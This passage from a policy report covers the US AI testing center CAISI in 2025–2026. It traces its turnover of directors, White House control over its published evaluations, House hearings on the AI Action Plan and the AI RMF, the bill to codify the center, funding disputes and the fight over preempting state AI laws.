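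The instruction may have applied only briefly, or officials may have exempted Chinese models. An exemption would explain the three summer assessments. A ban on reports about American models would be hard to detect because CAISI had not been publishing any.

CAISI last published findings on party narratives in December 2025, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation has none, and it came out on May 1, 2026, a month before the order. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, agent security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI may have dropped testing for party narratives to save time, or it may have continued privately. The White House had told it to publish such findings only "as appropriate."

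### Directors and the White House

CAISI had little stable leadership during these months. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job. It attributes the ouster to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. Those ties may have raised a real conflict of interest, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models. But frontier labs employ many of the people who know how to do this testing, so a rule against such ties would leave few candidates.

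The next director, Chris Fall, was in office at the time of the May agreements and resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on July 20 without giving a reason, and The Hill reported that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. At about the same time, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

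Reuters reported in October that CAISI officials were to move to the White House. In November the center still had no permanent director. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that it will politicize decisions about issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving this work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

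The concern about independence is reasonable, although CAISI was never legally independent. It belongs to a department the president controls, and Burns's removal came months before the new reporting line. NIST's practice of publishing results and methods that others could check gave CAISI's work some distance from politics. Under an informal arrangement, a White House office could weaken that practice without any public decision, by discouraging a report before anyone outside knew it existed.

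The argument for greater influence also has some support. The June order gave the main testing role to other agencies, and CAISI staff who work with the White House might regain some of it. Their findings could also influence decisions about unreleased models, to which CAISI has rare technical access. But those gains would be inside the government, and a company choosing between models would benefit only if CAISI kept publishing its findings.

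## How did House Science members and the rest of Congress respond?

Members of both parties wanted to write CAISI into law, but they said little in public about the AI RMF deletions. They argued more about cuts to NIST and about whether the federal government should override state AI laws.

On July 24, 2025, the day after the White House released the plan, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published a joint statement that backed better AI evaluations and objected to the plan's "partisan policies." On January 14, 2026, the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, held a hearing on the plan with OSTP director Michael Kratsios as the only witness.

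### One question about the deletions

Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), a lightly edited record of the hearing, contains only one exchange about the AI RMF. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, said the plan recommends that NIST revise the framework "to remove bias and discrimination." He asked how the changes would keep government guidance neutral and consistent with American values. Kratsios answered that NIST should focus on "advanced scientific metrology," the science of measurement, and that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" its work. He said the hope was "to depoliticize NIST as much as possible."

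Babin thanked him and moved on to the power grid. Neither man mentioned misinformation, diversity or climate change. Babin's description doesn't match the plan, because that bullet doesn't mention bias. He probably meant that the framework itself is biased, since he was asking about neutrality. Kratsios gave no example of political rhetoric in the framework and no date for the revision. His answer also leaves unclear what should happen to the framework's bias tests, which are themselves a kind of measurement.

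No Democrat asked about the deletions. Each member had five minutes, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, spent most of hers on Grok, the xAI chatbot that had been generating nonconsensual sexual images, some of them of children.

Two Democrats questioned the administration's claim to neutrality. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina asked about a December 2025 executive order on state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs." She wanted to know how the administration decides what is true, and Kratsios referred her three times to a White House budget office memo. Laura Friedman of California read out antisemitic posts by Grok and asked why agencies were buying a model with such an obvious slant. Kratsios said he was not familiar with those purchases but that agencies have to follow the administration's policy on buying language models.

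According to the House Science Committee's list, none of the amendments to the ten AI bills it approved on June 25, 2026 addressed the deletions. Members did support NIST work on related subjects, voting 35-0 for a bill on detecting AI-generated content and tracing where digital content came from, and 34-1 for one on measuring the energy and water that data centers use. Both bills resemble guidance that NIST would delete from the Generative AI Profile if it read the White House's instruction broadly.

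Members agreed only partly on data centers. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also wanted NIST to study their effects on surrounding communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered her amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would take up every idea.

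### Support for the testing center

The House Science Committee supported a testing center before the plan came out. In 2024 it approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a center similar to CAISI, according to the committee's background paper for the January hearing.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, praised CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation at the hearing and argued for establishing the center in statute. He said that CAISI's evaluations give regulators in different industries a shared "toolbox," so that each agency does not have to invent its own tests. He also called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency for work that needs continuity. This is a good argument, since the center had already changed its name and mission once by then.

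Kratsios called CAISI a very important part of the AI agenda but did not say whether Congress should codify it. He said it should focus on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. Later he told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He thought most companies would use smaller models adapted to fields such as finance or health, and that NIST would do the most good by developing ways to measure those.

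That is a reasonable view of where businesses need help, but it doesn't fit the plan well, because several of CAISI's main tasks in the plan are about frontier models. The work that Obernolte praised is also about frontier models.

Democrats had their own reasons to support the center. Beyer was pleased that the administration had continued it. Bill Foster of Illinois wanted NIST to bring companies together on standards for how AI agents communicate, because there were already at least six competing standards. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked how the government could reduce AI's risks without banning products, and Kratsios pointed to testing by NIST and CAISI. Lofgren did not discuss the center that day, though she complained that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI."

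### The AI Security and Innovation Act

On June 18, 2026, Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9363, to codify the center. Foushee, Babin and two other Republicans were original cosponsors. The committee approved the bill 29-0 a week later. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) called it "critical legislation" and described the center as a bipartisan initiative to measure the risks of advanced AI.

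Members debated the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. It would require the Commerce secretary to establish the center inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The bill predates the administration's renaming of the center in the autumn, so passing it unchanged would give the center a fourth name.

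Most of the duties are things CAISI already does or that the plan asked for:

- It would test advanced AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and look for security flaws and malign foreign activity.
- Companies outside adversary countries could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified testing of national and economic security risks.
- It would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and check whether companies adopt them.
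- It would compare American and adversary capabilities and report to Congress every year, including on gaps in its staff.

The bill does not mention the plan's test for Chinese Communist Party talking points. It also leaves the AI RMF alone.

The center would have no power to regulate. Information a company provides would be exempt from public records requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activity. These protections would encourage companies to cooperate, but a state regulator could not act on a danger a company disclosed only to CAISI.

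Two of the bill's provisions are relevant to CAISI's later troubles. The first would include the center's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. This would restore some of the access the center lost under the June 2026 executive order. The second would place the center in NIST by law, making it harder for the White House to move it. The Commerce secretary could study moving it, but only to another part of the department.

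The bill would do less to ensure that evaluations are published. The director "may" publish them "as the Director determines appropriate," following NIST's normal review procedures where practicable. The director would make that choice instead of the White House, but the Commerce secretary appoints the director, and nothing in the text would stop a superior from discouraging publication.

The committee added several duties by voice vote. Foster's amendment covers standards for AI agents, and Foushee's covers research on explaining how models work. An amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, has CAISI track AI systems that do AI research on their own. In January, Whitesides had asked Kratsios about AI that improves itself. Kratsios recommended funding research but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms." Tracking these systems is consistent with both men's positions.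 Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

Even if the bill passed, the section that creates the center would expire after five years. The bill's latest known action is the committee's approval on June 25, the last step listed on the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still pending as members looked ahead to the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

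### How much money CAISI would get

The main disagreement over H.R. 9363 was about funding and was not between the parties. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which Obernolte, its sponsor, called "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million.

| Measure | Amount for CAISI | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Provides money |
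| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Would permit spending |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | Would have permitted spending |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Would permit spending |

The amendment matched the yearly figure that FedScoop reported for Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act. He withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, and said the number should be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor. Roll Call reported that Babin also favored more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. He promised to work with the sponsors to "get that number right."

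Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on special hires. The bill lets the Commerce secretary bypass normal federal hiring and pay rules for up to 15 technical experts. Special pay matters because the center competes with AI companies for the same people. Fifteen experts could be a large addition to a small center, but they would have to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models and the new duties from the amendments.

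An authorization only permits spending, so even $100 million a year would have little effect until Congress appropriated it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group writing with other organizations and companies, noted that CAISI's $10 million for 2026 was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, out of $1.85 billion for the whole agency. The groups asked House appropriators to provide more for 2027.

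The House Appropriations Committee, by contrast, voted to cut NIST's overall budget. It approved its 2027 bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Those figures imply a 2026 budget of about $1.2 billion, so Hill Heat must be leaving out some of the money in the $1.85 billion total.

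In the latest known step on 2027 funding, the House passed a stopgap bill on July 22, listed in Amendment's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). A stopgap continues the previous year's programs, so if this one became law, CAISI's funding would probably stay near $10 million while it lasted.

### Cuts to NIST

At the January hearing, Democrats argued that the administration was giving NIST more work while cutting its staff. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected to a $325 million cut proposed in the president's 2026 budget request, which she said would eliminate 500 jobs in NIST's laboratory programs. She expected the cut to slow the agency's AI work and weaken its cybersecurity and privacy standards. Subramanyam, whose constituents include NIST employees, said the agency had already fired over 400 people. He asked how that fit with a new program to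 recruit technologists into government.

Kratsios called recruitment and the firings "separate issues," according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). He said he did not know the details at NIST, but that any organization should have the team best suited to its goals. He also argued that the administration had kept its proposed AI funding steady while trying to "right-size" the rest of the budget.

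His defense of the budget has some merit, because a cut to NIST doesn't have to reduce its AI work. But AI evaluation at NIST relies on a wider staff of measurement scientists and security specialists, and the plan recommends recruiting top AI researchers into NIST and CAISI, which layoffs make harder.

The administration also gave a political reason for the 2026 cut. It said NIST had funded awards for curricula that advance "a radical climate agenda," MeriTalk reported. This is close to the language of the plan's introduction and suggests that the White House's complaint about climate change at NIST went beyond the AI RMF.

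Republicans in Congress only partly followed the president on NIST funding. House appropriators proposed $1.28 billion for NIST in 2026, nearly $123 million more than the year before. At the hearing, though, Republican members mostly praised the plan and left discussion of cuts to Democrats.

### Letters about the publishing halt

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments. A Republican senator objected within weeks and a House Democrat objected in August, but neither wrote on behalf of the House Science Committee.

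Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 26. He supported the administration's effort to secure critical infrastructure and agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA) should have a role. The June order has the NSA and other agencies build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible."

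His reasons were mostly about competition with China. He argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His request would still let the NSA keep its own benchmarks classified while CAISI published results that carry less risk.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI had resumed publishing by then, and Khanna cited its July assessment of Kimi K3. He complained that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, and that it had no permanent director while Chinese models were perhaps only three to six months behind American ones.

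Khanna quoted the plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. Quoting the plan was an effective way to press a Republican administration, although the plan had left publication of the evaluations optional. He asked Lutnick to explain the directors' departures, the reported block on assessments and the removal of documents about CAISI's agreements with companies. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for disinformation and propaganda, and requested answers by September 1.

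He described the talking-points task as building on Biden-era work against disinformation and misinformation, and cited the Generative AI Profile in support. The White House would be unlikely to describe it that way, since it told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. But the two instructions overlap because, even if NIST doesn't use that word, a Chinese model that repeats false party claims is producing misinformation.

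Lofgren's prepared statement at the House Science Committee's June 25 markup did not mention the reported halt, which was then about two weeks old.

### State AI laws

The parties disagreed most openly about state AI laws, a subject outside NIST. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold federal broadband money. At the January hearing, Lofgren called the order unconstitutional. She did not defend every state law, and said California's governor had vetoed one bill, with the support of the state's congressional delegation, because it went too far. But she objected to blocking state laws while Congress passed nothing itself.

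Rivas called the idea a handout to "billionaire tech bros." Beyer pointed out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and that only one of about 80 bipartisan proposals from a House task force had become law.

Kratsios argued that 50 sets of rules favor large technology companies, which can afford to comply, over startups. Obernolte wanted Congress to define which questions belong to the federal government and leave the rest to the states. Beyer agreed that a strong national law should prevent "chaos" among the states. He and Obernolte disagreed partly about timing, since Obernolte wanted the federal government to act first and Beyer wanted states to stay free to act until it did.

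One of Beyer's examples was Colorado's effort to stop AI from discriminating in hiring. Colorado's law, as originally passed, pointed companies to the AI RMF. If Congress overrode that law, companies in Colorado would lose a legal reason to follow the framework, whatever NIST kept in it.

The dispute also affects CAISI. Obernolte's broader draft, which he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would both codify the center and override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). H.R. 9363 covers only the center, which made it much easier for Democrats to support.

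In July, Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk for the largest AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill was partly meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. By mid-September, Congress was still far from agreement on AI legislation and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).
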